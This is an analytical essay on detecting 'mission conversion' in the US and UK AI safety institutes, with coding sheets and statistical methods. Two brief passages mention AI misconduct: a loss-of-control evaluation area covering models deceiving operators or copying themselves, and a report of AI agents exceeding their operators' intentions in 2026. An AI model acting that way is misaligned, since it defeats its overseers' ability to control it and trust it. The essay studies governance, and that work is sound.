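# Indicators for detecting mission conversion in government AI safety bodies

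## What mission conversion is and which AI bodies are in question

Mission conversion happens when people redirect an existing institution to new purposes by reinterpreting its rules while leaving them formally in place. The institution keeps its office, staff positions and legal basis, but may no longer do what its founders set it up to do. The idea comes from political science, where scholars use it to explain how legislatures, welfare programs and regulators change over long periods without being abolished. It is also useful for studying the government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence, a newer and much smaller group. Two of them, one American and one British, began in 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and both have since been renamed.

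A change of purpose is harder to establish than a change of name. When a legislature repeals a law or a minister closes an agency, there is a date, a document and usually a public argument. Conversion can happen without any of these. Confirming that an office still exists and still employs people to test AI models reveals little about what the testing is now for. The evidence has to come from traces that the body leaves on the public record, and most of those traces have more than one explanation.

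### Four kinds of gradual change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four ways in which institutions change, following a scheme that Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen published in 2005. In this literature, "rules" include informal norms as well as formal law, so the term covers an agency's mandate.

Displacement replaces existing rules with new ones. It can happen abruptly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as in China and Cuba, where market institutions have competed with state-controlled ones, which weaken as more people switch to the market. Layering adds new rules on top of existing ones or beside them. A legislature that adds a voucher option to a school system keeps the neighborhood schools, but over time the vouchers may undermine those schools and their local financing.

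Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effects change because circumstances have changed. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by neglecting to shift parliamentary seats toward the cities as the population urbanized. In conversion, the rules also stay formally the same, but people interpret and apply them in new ways. The YMCA began with a primarily religious mission, and over a long period new leaders turned it into a broad community organization.

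Mahoney and Thelen separate the four types by asking what happens to the old rules and whether new ones arrive:

| Type of change | What happens to the old rules | Do new rules arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | They disappear | Yes |
| Layering | They stay in place, with additions on top or alongside | Yes |
| Drift | They stay on the books, but nobody updates them and their effect shifts | No |
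| Conversion | They stay on the books and in active use, but people apply them differently | No |

Drift and conversion both change the effect of existing rules without adding new ones. In drift, the effect changes through neglect, because nobody adapts the rule to new conditions. In conversion, somebody changes the effect by exploiting an ambiguity in the rule. Drift can also be deliberate, since politicians can block an update on purpose. A testing body could suffer either. It would drift if its mandate and resources stayed the same while AI models became far more capable, leaving it to cover a shrinking share of the risk. It would undergo conversion if officials told the same testers to spend their time on work that helps domestic companies sell abroad, and still called that work "evaluation".

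A body has undergone conversion if its purpose has changed, and whether the new purpose is worse is a separate judgment. Mahoney and Thelen give the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as an example of a body that conversion strengthened. The US Congress created it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and kept it weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts interpreted the law broadly, and a weak provision became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

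Gradual change often becomes visible only over a longer period than most studies cover, and the AI bodies have existed for only three years. The British House of Lords, for example, went from a stronghold of hereditary privilege to a significant defender of civil liberties through reforms in 1911, 1958 and 2000. An observer who looked at any single decade could easily have missed the direction of change.

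### Why conversion is hard to see, and why politicians may prefer it

In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) call the two processes "hidden faces of institutional change". Their example of drift is the US federal minimum wage. It is not indexed to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a law to raise it. Opponents of a high minimum wage can therefore erode it by blocking increases, without ever voting to cut it.

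The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 is an example of conversion. Congress passed it amid widespread concern about corporate collusion, to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing also restrained trade, so a law aimed at business combinations was used against organized labor. Because the courts changed the law's interpretation and not its text, someone reading only the statute would not have noticed the change.

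This makes redirection politically attractive. It requires only control over the people who apply the rules, whereas open repeal requires a majority and gives the institution's defenders a date to organize around and a person to blame. Mahoney and Thelen note that challengers who lack the power to destroy an institution may still be able to exploit its ambiguities and bend it toward their own ends.

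Conversion is easier in some institutions than in others, though. Mahoney and Thelen expect it where defenders of the status quo have little power to veto changes and the rules leave wide discretion to those who interpret and enforce them. Strong defenders can usually block a hostile reinterpretation as well as a repeal, so their opponents tend to fall back on drift or layering. Where vetoes are weak but the rules leave little room for interpretation, displacement is more likely.

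### What an AI safety body does

The American and British bodies do broadly the same work. They test AI models, research risks and testing methods, write guidance, and exchange information with companies, other agencies and each other. In the first half of 2026, for example, the US body made an agreement to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a document drawing on practitioner workshops and a literature review. In Britain, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October 2026 that the institute would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised a first list of priority areas the same afternoon.

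The core of the job is testing, usually through model evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model's capabilities, risks or safeguards. Testers can use the public version of a model already on the market, and they can download an "open-weight" model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) and run it themselves, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Once they have access, they pick a capability that worries them, such as breaking into computer networks, and build tasks whose outcome they can check. They run the model on each task several times, because its behavior varies between attempts, and compare the scores with those of earlier models or skilled people. To test safeguards, they try to make the model give help that its developer has trained it to refuse, and record how much effort this takes.

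In May 2026, the UK institute published tests that measured the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above the trend. Doubling every five months is roughly a fivefold increase each year. This is the kind of outside change that causes drift in a body with a fixed mandate and fixed resources.

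*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a contrast with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The AI bodies run the equivalent of crash tests and sometimes publish the results, but they cannot compel a company to act on them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the British institute is not a regulator and has no statutory right to see a model. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

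This makes conversion harder to identify than it would be at a regulator, where a change of direction shows in the fines it stops imposing and the licenses it begins to grant. At a testing body, the only evidence is its choice of what to test, whom to tell and what to publish. The same evaluation of a foreign model can warn the public about a danger and support a claim that domestic products are better, so a body may keep doing the same work while its purpose changes.

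### The two bodies from 2023 to late 2026

The American body has had three names, and it is simplest to call it the US center throughout.

- In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page.
- In August 2024 it signed formal agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, according to another unofficial page of the same title, *US AI Safety Institute*.
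- In late 2024 it carried out its first joint model evaluations with the British institute, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, as Longterm Wiki records.
- In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* covered as a sign of the Trump administration's priority on innovation.
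- In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and NIST announced the results.
- In July 2026 its director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported.
- In August 2026 Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News, although NIST has since issued guidance on incident response under the center's newest name.
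- By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at a time when federal agencies were carrying out President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence", a scramble that Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, documented at NASA.
- On October 12, 2026 news broke of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information.
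- In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was an informal one, as ABC News reported.

The UK institute's record is less turbulent.

- In 2023 the British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute.
- In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which preserved the initials AISI.
- On September 7, 2026 Narayan told Parliament about AI agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions over the summer, in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had reported.
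- On September 23, 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would step back from that full-time post and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
- On October 12, 2026 the minister said that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to retain the institute's access to models before release, and that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon; Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, put its technical staff at more than 100.
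- On October 23, 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- On November 18, 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, which lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

### How far the theory fits

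In the textbook case of conversion, the name and legal text stay the same and only their use changes. Neither AI body matches that description, because both have changed names and neither had its own founding statute. The Commerce Department created the US center inside an existing agency. The British institute's website, which carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), describes the institute as a research organization within a government department. Both bodies still have technical staff, working relationships with AI companies and a testing function. The textbook definition is best understood as a pure case that real bodies match to varying degrees.

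Without statutes, the bodies' original missions rest on announcements, speeches and strategy papers. These are looser than legislation, so they leave more room to reinterpret a mission and more room for honest disagreement about whether that has happened. A minister or a commerce secretary can also redirect the body without asking the legislature for a vote. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion under these conditions, where vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. It is therefore reasonable to look for conversion, but the conditions are not evidence that it took place.

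There is also a reason for doubt. If no statute protects a body, closing it is nearly as easy as redirecting it, so the usual motive for conversion, avoiding a fight over repeal, is much weaker. A government hostile to AI testing could have shut the US center down. The center most likely survived because it was worth keeping. According to Reuters, it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) before deployment, and ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. But the center's survival is compatible both with its being redirected and with its being left to do its original job.

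The four types can also mix. When Lutnick renamed the US center in 2025, he kept its testing and guidance work and gave it a new task of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, as Nextgov reported. Strictly speaking, adding a task beside existing ones is layering, and it would become hard to distinguish from conversion only if the new task began to govern how the center did the old ones. In Britain, the government has placed an AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister alongside the institute, and it also plans an AI Biosecurity Lab. These additions around the institute might one day outgrow it, or they might take on work it was never meant to do.

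### Six families of signals

An indicator of conversion is an observable sign that is more likely if conversion has happened than if it has not. A sign that is just as common at bodies whose purpose has stayed the same is not evidence of conversion, however dramatic it looks. Political scientists, including Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston, have worked on turning the definitions of gradual change into tests of this kind. The available signs for AI safety bodies fall into six groups.

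Official wording includes a body's name, its mission statement and how ministers describe its job. Budget signals include the total and, where the accounts are detailed enough, the activities funded. Staff signals include who leads the body, which specialists it hires or loses, and who they report to. Publication signals include evaluations, research and guidance, as well as long periods without any. Partners are the companies, governments and nonprofit groups that the body signs agreements or shares results with.

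The remaining family of indicators, the mix of work, covers how a body divides its effort between evaluation and promotion. Promotion here means work intended mainly to advance the adoption, sale or international standing of a country's AI industry. Of the six families, this one is closest to what conversion means. It is also the hardest for an outsider to measure because it depends on how staff spend their time, whereas a name change is easy for a government to make and visible to anyone.

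## Fixing the original mission and ruling out other explanations

Claiming that an institution has undergone conversion means comparing its present work with the work its founders gave it. This comparison requires a written record of the original mission and a test that distinguishes conversion from changes a government office makes for ordinary reasons.

### Observable indicators of gradual change

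Scholars had described drift, layering and conversion well before they had a reliable way to tell them apart in practice. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argue that the earlier work lacked clear empirical indicators, which weakened any finding that a case belonged under one label and not another. They propose indicators for each process and check them against published studies in political economy. A researcher using their scheme examines four things:

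- initial ambiguity, or how much room the original rules leave for different readings
- how structures induce change, meaning the features of the institution or its setting that open the way
- the resources of change agents, who are the people pressing for something different
- the final outcome

The definitions of the three processes lead to different expectations on each point.

| | Drift | Conversion | Layering |
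|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ambiguity | Can be low; even an exact figure such as the minimum wage can drift | High, because officials need wording they can read in a new way | Can be low, because reformers leave the old wording alone |
| How structures induce change | Nothing in the rules keeps them up to date, and opponents can block updates | Officials who apply the rules have wide discretion | Defenders can protect the old rules but cannot stop additions |
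| Resources of change agents | Power to block an update | Control over the people who apply the rules | Enough support to add a rule or a body |
| Final outcome | Same rules and purpose, different effect | Same rules, different purpose | Old and new rules side by side |

Both AI bodies already meet the first three conditions for conversion, so evidence that it has happened has to come from the outcome.

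Rocco and Thurston look there for evidence that officials apply the same rules differently, define the institution's goals differently, or use its tools for other purposes. Suppose a company voluntarily agreed to let government testers look for dangers in its models. Officials would be applying that agreement differently if they began using it mainly to help the company win government customers. A change in goals would show in how directors and ministers explain why the testing matters. Staff would be using a tool for another purpose if they advertised domestic models with tasks designed to find dangerous capabilities. Goals are the easiest of these to observe because officials state them in public, but officials can restate them without changing anything else.

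Rocco and Thurston warn that conversion can occur without a given indicator, and that an indicator can appear without conversion. They also caution that these processes seldom show up as direct shifts in budgets. A steady budget is therefore weak evidence that a mission is intact. Philip Selznick found in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority that outsiders can redirect an agency while its funding and formal purpose stay in place.

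By Mahoney and Thelen's account, both AI bodies are likely places for conversion because vetoes are weak and discretion is wide. Jacob Hacker's 2004 matrix, reproduced in Béland and Powell's *Continuity and change in social policy* (2016), instead puts this combination under "revision", in which a government openly reforms, replaces or eliminates a policy because it faces few obstacles. Hacker expects conversion where discretion is wide but formal change is difficult.

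Hacker's version fits part of the American record better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US center's 2025 name and its new task. Researchers should therefore record announced and unannounced changes separately. The announced changes may amount to open revision, and the case for conversion in the strict sense depends mostly on the unannounced ones.

### What the founding documents contain

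The British government wrote its intentions down in some detail. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told the chair of a House of Lords committee on November 2, 2023 that the government would publish a document that day outlining the new institute's functions and scope, in a letter titled *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The document was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In it, the department gave the institute the mission of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and named three core functions:

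- evaluating advanced AI systems, including their dangerous capabilities, their safety and security, and their effects on society
- driving foundational research on AI safety
- exchanging information, on a voluntary basis, with policymakers, companies, other countries, academics, civil society and the public

The department also named four areas that early evaluations would probably cover. The first was "dual-use" capabilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in hacking, biology or disinformation. The second was societal impacts, including bias, manipulation, privacy and effects on democracy. The third was whether a system's safeguards held up under attack. The fourth was loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. The AI Safety Institute repeated the three core functions in a later paper on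 its approach to evaluations, so they were not limited to the launch announcement.

The founding paper also limits the institute's role. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release a model. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had two further jobs: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that both stayed in the department as policy functions. The government thus chose to separate safety work from work closer to promotion. If the institute later took up the second kind, it would be departing from a decision on record.

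Other passages make later change harder to judge. The department said the institute would adjust its activities within its headline mission and perform the three functions "initially". It placed both safety and security in scope, defining AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating deliberate or accidental harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft or leaks. More security work is therefore compatible with the original mission, but ending work on bias would remove something the department had named. The department also expected safer AI to "pave the way for increased adoption", so a minister who links testing to adoption today is not introducing a new idea.

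The U.S. institute's original mission was less specific. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST launched the institute at President Biden's direction, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released its strategic vision in May 2024. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, set out and spread safety practices, and support the institutions and communities that coordinate on safety. The planned work included testing advanced models for potential and emerging risks, writing guidelines on evaluation and risk mitigation, and technical research.

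### Turning the documents into a coding sheet

A coding sheet is a form, written before anyone looks at the evidence, that sets which category each piece belongs in. The two founding documents overlap enough that one coding sheet works for both.

| Code | Function | British founding paper, 2023 | US strategic vision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Evaluation | Core function, with four named areas | Testing of advanced models for potential and emerging risks |
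| R | Research | Core function | Goal: advance the science of AI safety |
| G | Guidance | Not a separate function; best practices and governance tools come under research | Goal: set out and spread safety practices |
| X | Exchange of information | Core function | Goal: support institutions, communities and coordination |
| P | Promotion | Not a function; related taskforce work stays in the department | Not among the three goals |
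| O | Other | Anything else, including regulation and release decisions, which the paper rules out | Anything else |

The coder applies the sheet to one report, agreement, job advertisement, speech or budget line at a time. For each item, the coder records the date, the code, the audience, whose model the staff tested (if any), and whether the government announced a change. British evaluations need a second code for the area they cover, because the number of evaluations could stay steady even if a whole area, such as societal impacts, disappeared.

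Some items will fit two codes. A comparison of a Chinese model with American ones is evaluation if staff mainly measured how easily users could misuse the models, and closer to promotion if they mainly measured price and performance. A report that does both should get both codes. The coder should go by what the staff did and ignore the benefit a press release claims for it, because even the British founding paper linked safety to adoption.

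The sheet also needs a rule for how much change counts as conversion. Béland and Powell describe a scheme in which the political scientist Peter Hall separated changes in the settings of a policy instrument, changes in the instruments themselves and changes in the goals behind them. Running more cyber tests and fewer bias tests changes a setting, while replacing public testing with classified testing changes an instrument. Conversion requires a change in goals, which Béland and Powell note is hard to establish empirically.

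A workable rule would therefore require more than one sign. For example, a researcher could decide to report conversion only if at least two kinds of evidence showed that, for at least a year, a founding function had stopped or had served a purpose outside codes E to X. These thresholds are a matter of judgment. A year is long enough to include a budget cycle, and requiring a second kind of evidence means that a name change alone can't settle the question. It matters most that the researcher chooses the thresholds before seeing the results.

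### Which document counts when there is no statute

A researcher would normally take an agency's original mission from the law that created it. But the US center still lacks formal authorization from Congress, as FedScoop notes, and the British institute is based on a policy paper, so several documents could serve as the baseline, including launch speeches, strategies and later budget requests.

The best baseline for the original mission is the earliest document in which the responsible authority lists the body's functions. Earlier announcements can help interpret that document, and later ones are evidence of change. Using the most recent mission statement instead would make conversion impossible to detect, because each rewrite would become the new baseline. Even the earliest document may have been revised since publication. The British government's website marks the founding paper as updated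 on January 17, 2024, so a researcher should work from a saved, dated copy.

A reasonable objection to this choice is that new governments are entitled to set new missions, and that the original ones have lapsed. The website also labels the British paper as the work of the Sunak government, which left office in 2024. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, reported concern about the institute's fate as a result. The objection is a fair argument about legitimacy and supports Hacker's category of open revision. But the founding documents still work as a yardstick, because a researcher can measure how far a body has moved from its starting point without claiming that it had a duty to stay there.

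Congress could still establish the American center in statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to do so in 2024, as Baksh reported, and introduced another, H.R. 9363, in June 2026. The House Science Committee approved the new bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That vote is the last action listed on the American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In July Obernolte proposed a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reporting for the largest AI developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

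The draft text of H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would place a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. This name differs again from the one Reuters gave in October. The center's three activities would be measuring AI risks, including those to national and economic security; supporting the exchange of information between federal agencies and outside organizations; and ensuring continued US leadership in the research, development and evaluation of AI systems.

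The first two are close to the 2024 vision. Leadership in developing AI systems is a competitive aim that was not among the vision's three goals, and the bill would make it part of the center's legal purpose. The director would also have to compare American AI capabilities with those of foreign adversaries. The word "safety" does not appear in the draft.

On other points the bill would leave the director free to choose:

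- Companies would take part in testing voluntarily, and the center would have no regulatory or enforcement powers.
- The director would have to publish standards and guidelines, but could decide whether to publish evaluations.
- The center could not make a company's information public without the company's consent, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity.
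- The director would define which "frontier systems" the law covers, and could take any other action necessary for the three activities.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, although the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the draft's cap of 15 specially hired technical experts.

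A statute passed now would create a second baseline for judging changes after enactment, but it could not settle what the center was for in 2023. It might also make conversion more likely. Today an administration can change the center openly. If Congress wrote the three activities into law, changing them would take another act of Congress, but the director would still have wide discretion over how to carry them out. Hacker's matrix associates that combination with conversion. Mahoney and Thelen would expect drift instead if defenders of the law had strong vetoes.

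The bill would also require the commerce secretary to send two congressional committees an annual report containing the center's budget and describing its goals, priorities and metrics. Researchers could compare these reports from year to year, which would make any change easier to see.

### Rival explanations for the same signals

Five innocent explanations come up often enough to check every time.

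An institute may change its priorities without changing its mission. If models are getting better at hacking much faster than at manipulating people, a testing body faithful to its mission should move staff to cyber work. The British founding paper allows this kind of adjustment. A shift in priorities is a stronger explanation when the new work still fits codes E to X and the risk changed before the staffing did. It is a weaker one when the neglected risk is still growing and nobody else in government has taken it over.

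General budget cuts can look like hostility to a body's mission. Comparing the body's cuts with those at its parent department and similar offices helps distinguish the two. If NIST and the US center each lost 20 percent of their funding, the cut would be almost no evidence that the center's mission had changed. A 50 percent cut to the center would need further explanation, as would a 20 percent cut that fell entirely on one of its founding functions.

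Secrecy is the hardest of the five explanations to rule out. ABC News reported that the US center had halted publishing. Its staff could have stopped doing the research, or they could still be doing it and sending the results only to security officials. The center's website would look the same in either case, so a researcher has to look for evidence elsewhere, such as companies' own reports that mention government testing, job advertisements, new access agreements and testimony to legislators. Secrecy can also itself be a change of mission. The British founding paper said the institute would exchange information with the public, among others, so an institute that tested as much as ever but shared its results only with ministers would have kept function E and cut back function X.

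Sometimes a government changes its terminology everywhere, as the Trump administration did with "super intelligence" in 2026. A change that also affects offices with no role in AI safety is poor evidence about the center's mission. The 2025 renaming is more informative because Lutnick chose it specifically for the center.

Drift would show up as longer delays between a model's release and its evaluation, a smaller share of new models tested, and older tests that all leading models pass. Conversion would show up as staff time moving toward a purpose that the founding documents did not include. A researcher who only counts evaluations could mistake one for the other, since the count could fall in both cases.

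More than one of these explanations can be true at once, with or without conversion. A minister who wants to redirect an institute may find an austerity program convenient, because cuts that everyone expects need little justification. Checking the other explanations therefore shows how much of the signal they leave unexplained, but it seldom rules out conversion.

### Is conversion in the eye of the observer?

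Some scholars doubt that the question has a factual answer. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, points out that whether a gradual change counts as "transformative" depends on how the observer understands the institution's inner political logic. If observers disagree about that logic, the classification can become a semantic dispute. For example, someone who thinks the British institute existed to protect the public from every kind of AI harm will see its mission as having narrowed, while someone who thinks it existed to warn the state about extreme risks will see continuity.

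The literature on welfare states shows how long such disputes can last. Béland and Powell find that scholars have no generally accepted measure of policy change and often call a change "significant" without defining the term. Scholars have also disagreed about which evidence to use. Many early studies used total social spending, until the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen objected that people had hardly struggled for spending as such and argued for measuring social rights. Later researchers defended spending figures, particularly when broken down by program. Béland and Powell take one remedy from the political scientist Martin Seeleib-Kaiser, which is to specify a time frame and categories for judging significance in any analysis of change.

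A coding sheet fixed in advance does both. It also makes disagreement measurable, because two people can code the same items separately and compare their answers. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders classify 40 reports and agree on 32, or 80 percent, when chance alone would have produced 50 percent. Kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. The eight disputed reports are worth reading closely because they show where the categories are unclear.

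High agreement would not fully answer Capoccia, because two coders can consistently apply the same mistaken idea of the institution. The remaining disagreement is about how to read the founding documents, and a researcher can test its effect by coding the evidence under two readings. On a broad reading, the British institute's mission is only to minimize surprise, and almost any test of an advanced model qualifies. On a narrow reading, the mission includes all three functions and all four evaluation areas, and dropping one area counts as a departure. If both readings lead to the same verdict, the observer's theory has made little difference. Otherwise, the researcher should report the verdict from each reading.

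Anyone drafting such a sheet in late 2026 will know that both bodies have changed their names, so "in advance" can only mean before coding the evidence. A researcher could still choose categories that guarantee a particular result, even unintentionally. Taking the categories from documents written in 2023 and 2024 and publishing the sheet before the coding starts both limit that freedom.

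## Names, mission statements and official wording

Official wording is the easiest of the six families of signals to collect because governments publish it. It is harder to distinguish changes in what a body is supposed to do from changes in vocabulary, and the coding sheet is more useful for this than word counts.

### Comparing two versions of a mission

The first step is to gather dated copies of the body's mission page, along with the speeches and press releases in which ministers describe its job. The dates matter because officials edit old pages. NIST added a paragraph about the institute's 2025 renaming to its November 2024 press release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and the page now lists May 2026 as its update date. Anyone who quoted the page as a 2024 document could attribute a sentence from the Trump administration to the Biden administration.

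Archived copies solve this problem where they exist. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke et al., 2021) says that the United States has no meaningful policy for preserving what agencies put on their websites. Researchers there rely mainly on the Wayback Machine, a nonprofit archive that saves copies at irregular intervals. Since 2013, British law has required everything published on the UK web to go to the British Library.

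The second step is to list the functions in each version, code each one using the sheet, and mark it as kept, added, dropped, or moved up or down the list. It helps to separate dropped functions that a minister has said the body will no longer perform from those that are only missing from the text, because a short text may leave out a function to save space.

The third step is to compare how often particular words occur. The usual measure is the log-odds ratio. If a word occurs *a* times in an older text of *n* words and *b* times in a newer text of *m* words, then:

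log-odds ratio = ln [ (a / (n − a)) ÷ (b / (m − b)) ]

If "safety" occurs 12 times per 1,000 words before a change and 3 times per 1,000 after it, its odds are 12/988 (0.0121) before and 3/997 (0.0030) after. The ratio of the first to the second is about 4.04, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A logarithm of zero would mean no change. A rise from 3 to 12 would give −1.4, so increases and decreases of the same proportion are the same distance from zero.

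The result is unstable for short texts. Its approximate standard error is the square root of 1/a + 1/(n − a) + 1/b + 1/(m − b), and the smallest count dominates that sum. The same fall in the rate gives very different ranges at different lengths:

| Words in each text | Uses before | Uses after | Log-odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
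| 10,000 | 120 | 30 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most mission pages are no longer than the texts in the top row, and at that length the data are compatible with the word having become more common. If a word disappears completely, the formula divides by zero, and the standard fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. The ranges in the table are too narrow because they treat each word as an independent draw, while writers who use a word once tend to use it again.

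### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but added that Britain could not have the benefits of AI without mitigating its risks.

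The baseline is what the previous UK government promised when it launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, and that its research would provide tools for checking training data for bias. The founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed four evaluation areas, including societal impacts, which the department expected to expand as the institute grew.

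The UK government explained the 2025 change in three main documents, which differ on whether anything had changed. The first was a press release on February 14, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

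| | Press release, February 14 | Letter, February 24 | Written statement, February 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | It "will not focus" on them | Its work "doesn't centre on" them |
| National security in AI policy | "Will become" a founding principle | No equivalent line | "Will continue to be" a driving principle |
| The institute's priorities | A "reset", though its work "won't change" | The name "better reflects" its focus | The ones staff "have always focussed on" |

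The future tense in the letter suggests a decision to stop or avoid something, while the present tense in the statement suggests that it describes existing practice. Kyle issued both on the same day, so a researcher who found only one could be misled.

Coding the functions shows what changed more clearly than coding the tenses does. The government kept work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. It also continued to treat loss of control as a possible risk. Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The government added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It excluded bias, which the founding paper had named, and freedom of speech, which was not among that paper's four evaluation areas. The letter and statement do not mention privacy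 or psychological harm, which the paper had also named.

A word count would have missed the written statement's exclusion of bias. "Bias" occurs twice in the statement, which is about 650 words long, and twice in the 2023 launch release, which is roughly three times as long, so the word was more frequent in the document that ruled the subject out. Two uses in each document are too few for the difference to be statistically meaningful, but longer texts would have the same problem, because "will study bias" and "will not study bias" add equally to the count.

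Critics saw the change as close to conversion. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had earlier committed to tackling such risks through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so. The founding paper had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organizations whose work the AI Safety Institute's societal evaluations would build on. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations".

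On the other reading, the government was clarifying what the institute already did. Ian Hogarth, its chair since the launch, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. He was well placed to know, although a serving chair also has reasons to present a minister's decision as continuity. The founding paper had put both safety and security in scope. Kyle said that other teams in his department were handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. He also cited a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. An outside change of that kind can justify new priorities under an old mission.

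Kyle's "always" does not fit the 2023 documents, which plainly included bias. It may still accurately describe how staff had spent their time, though the institute's publications are better evidence of that than any minister's statement. Taken alone, the wording shows an announced narrowing within one of four evaluation areas. This is a departure from the original mission only if that mission is read narrowly. On either reading it is not a new purpose, because the institute's remit already included studying crime and weapons risks.

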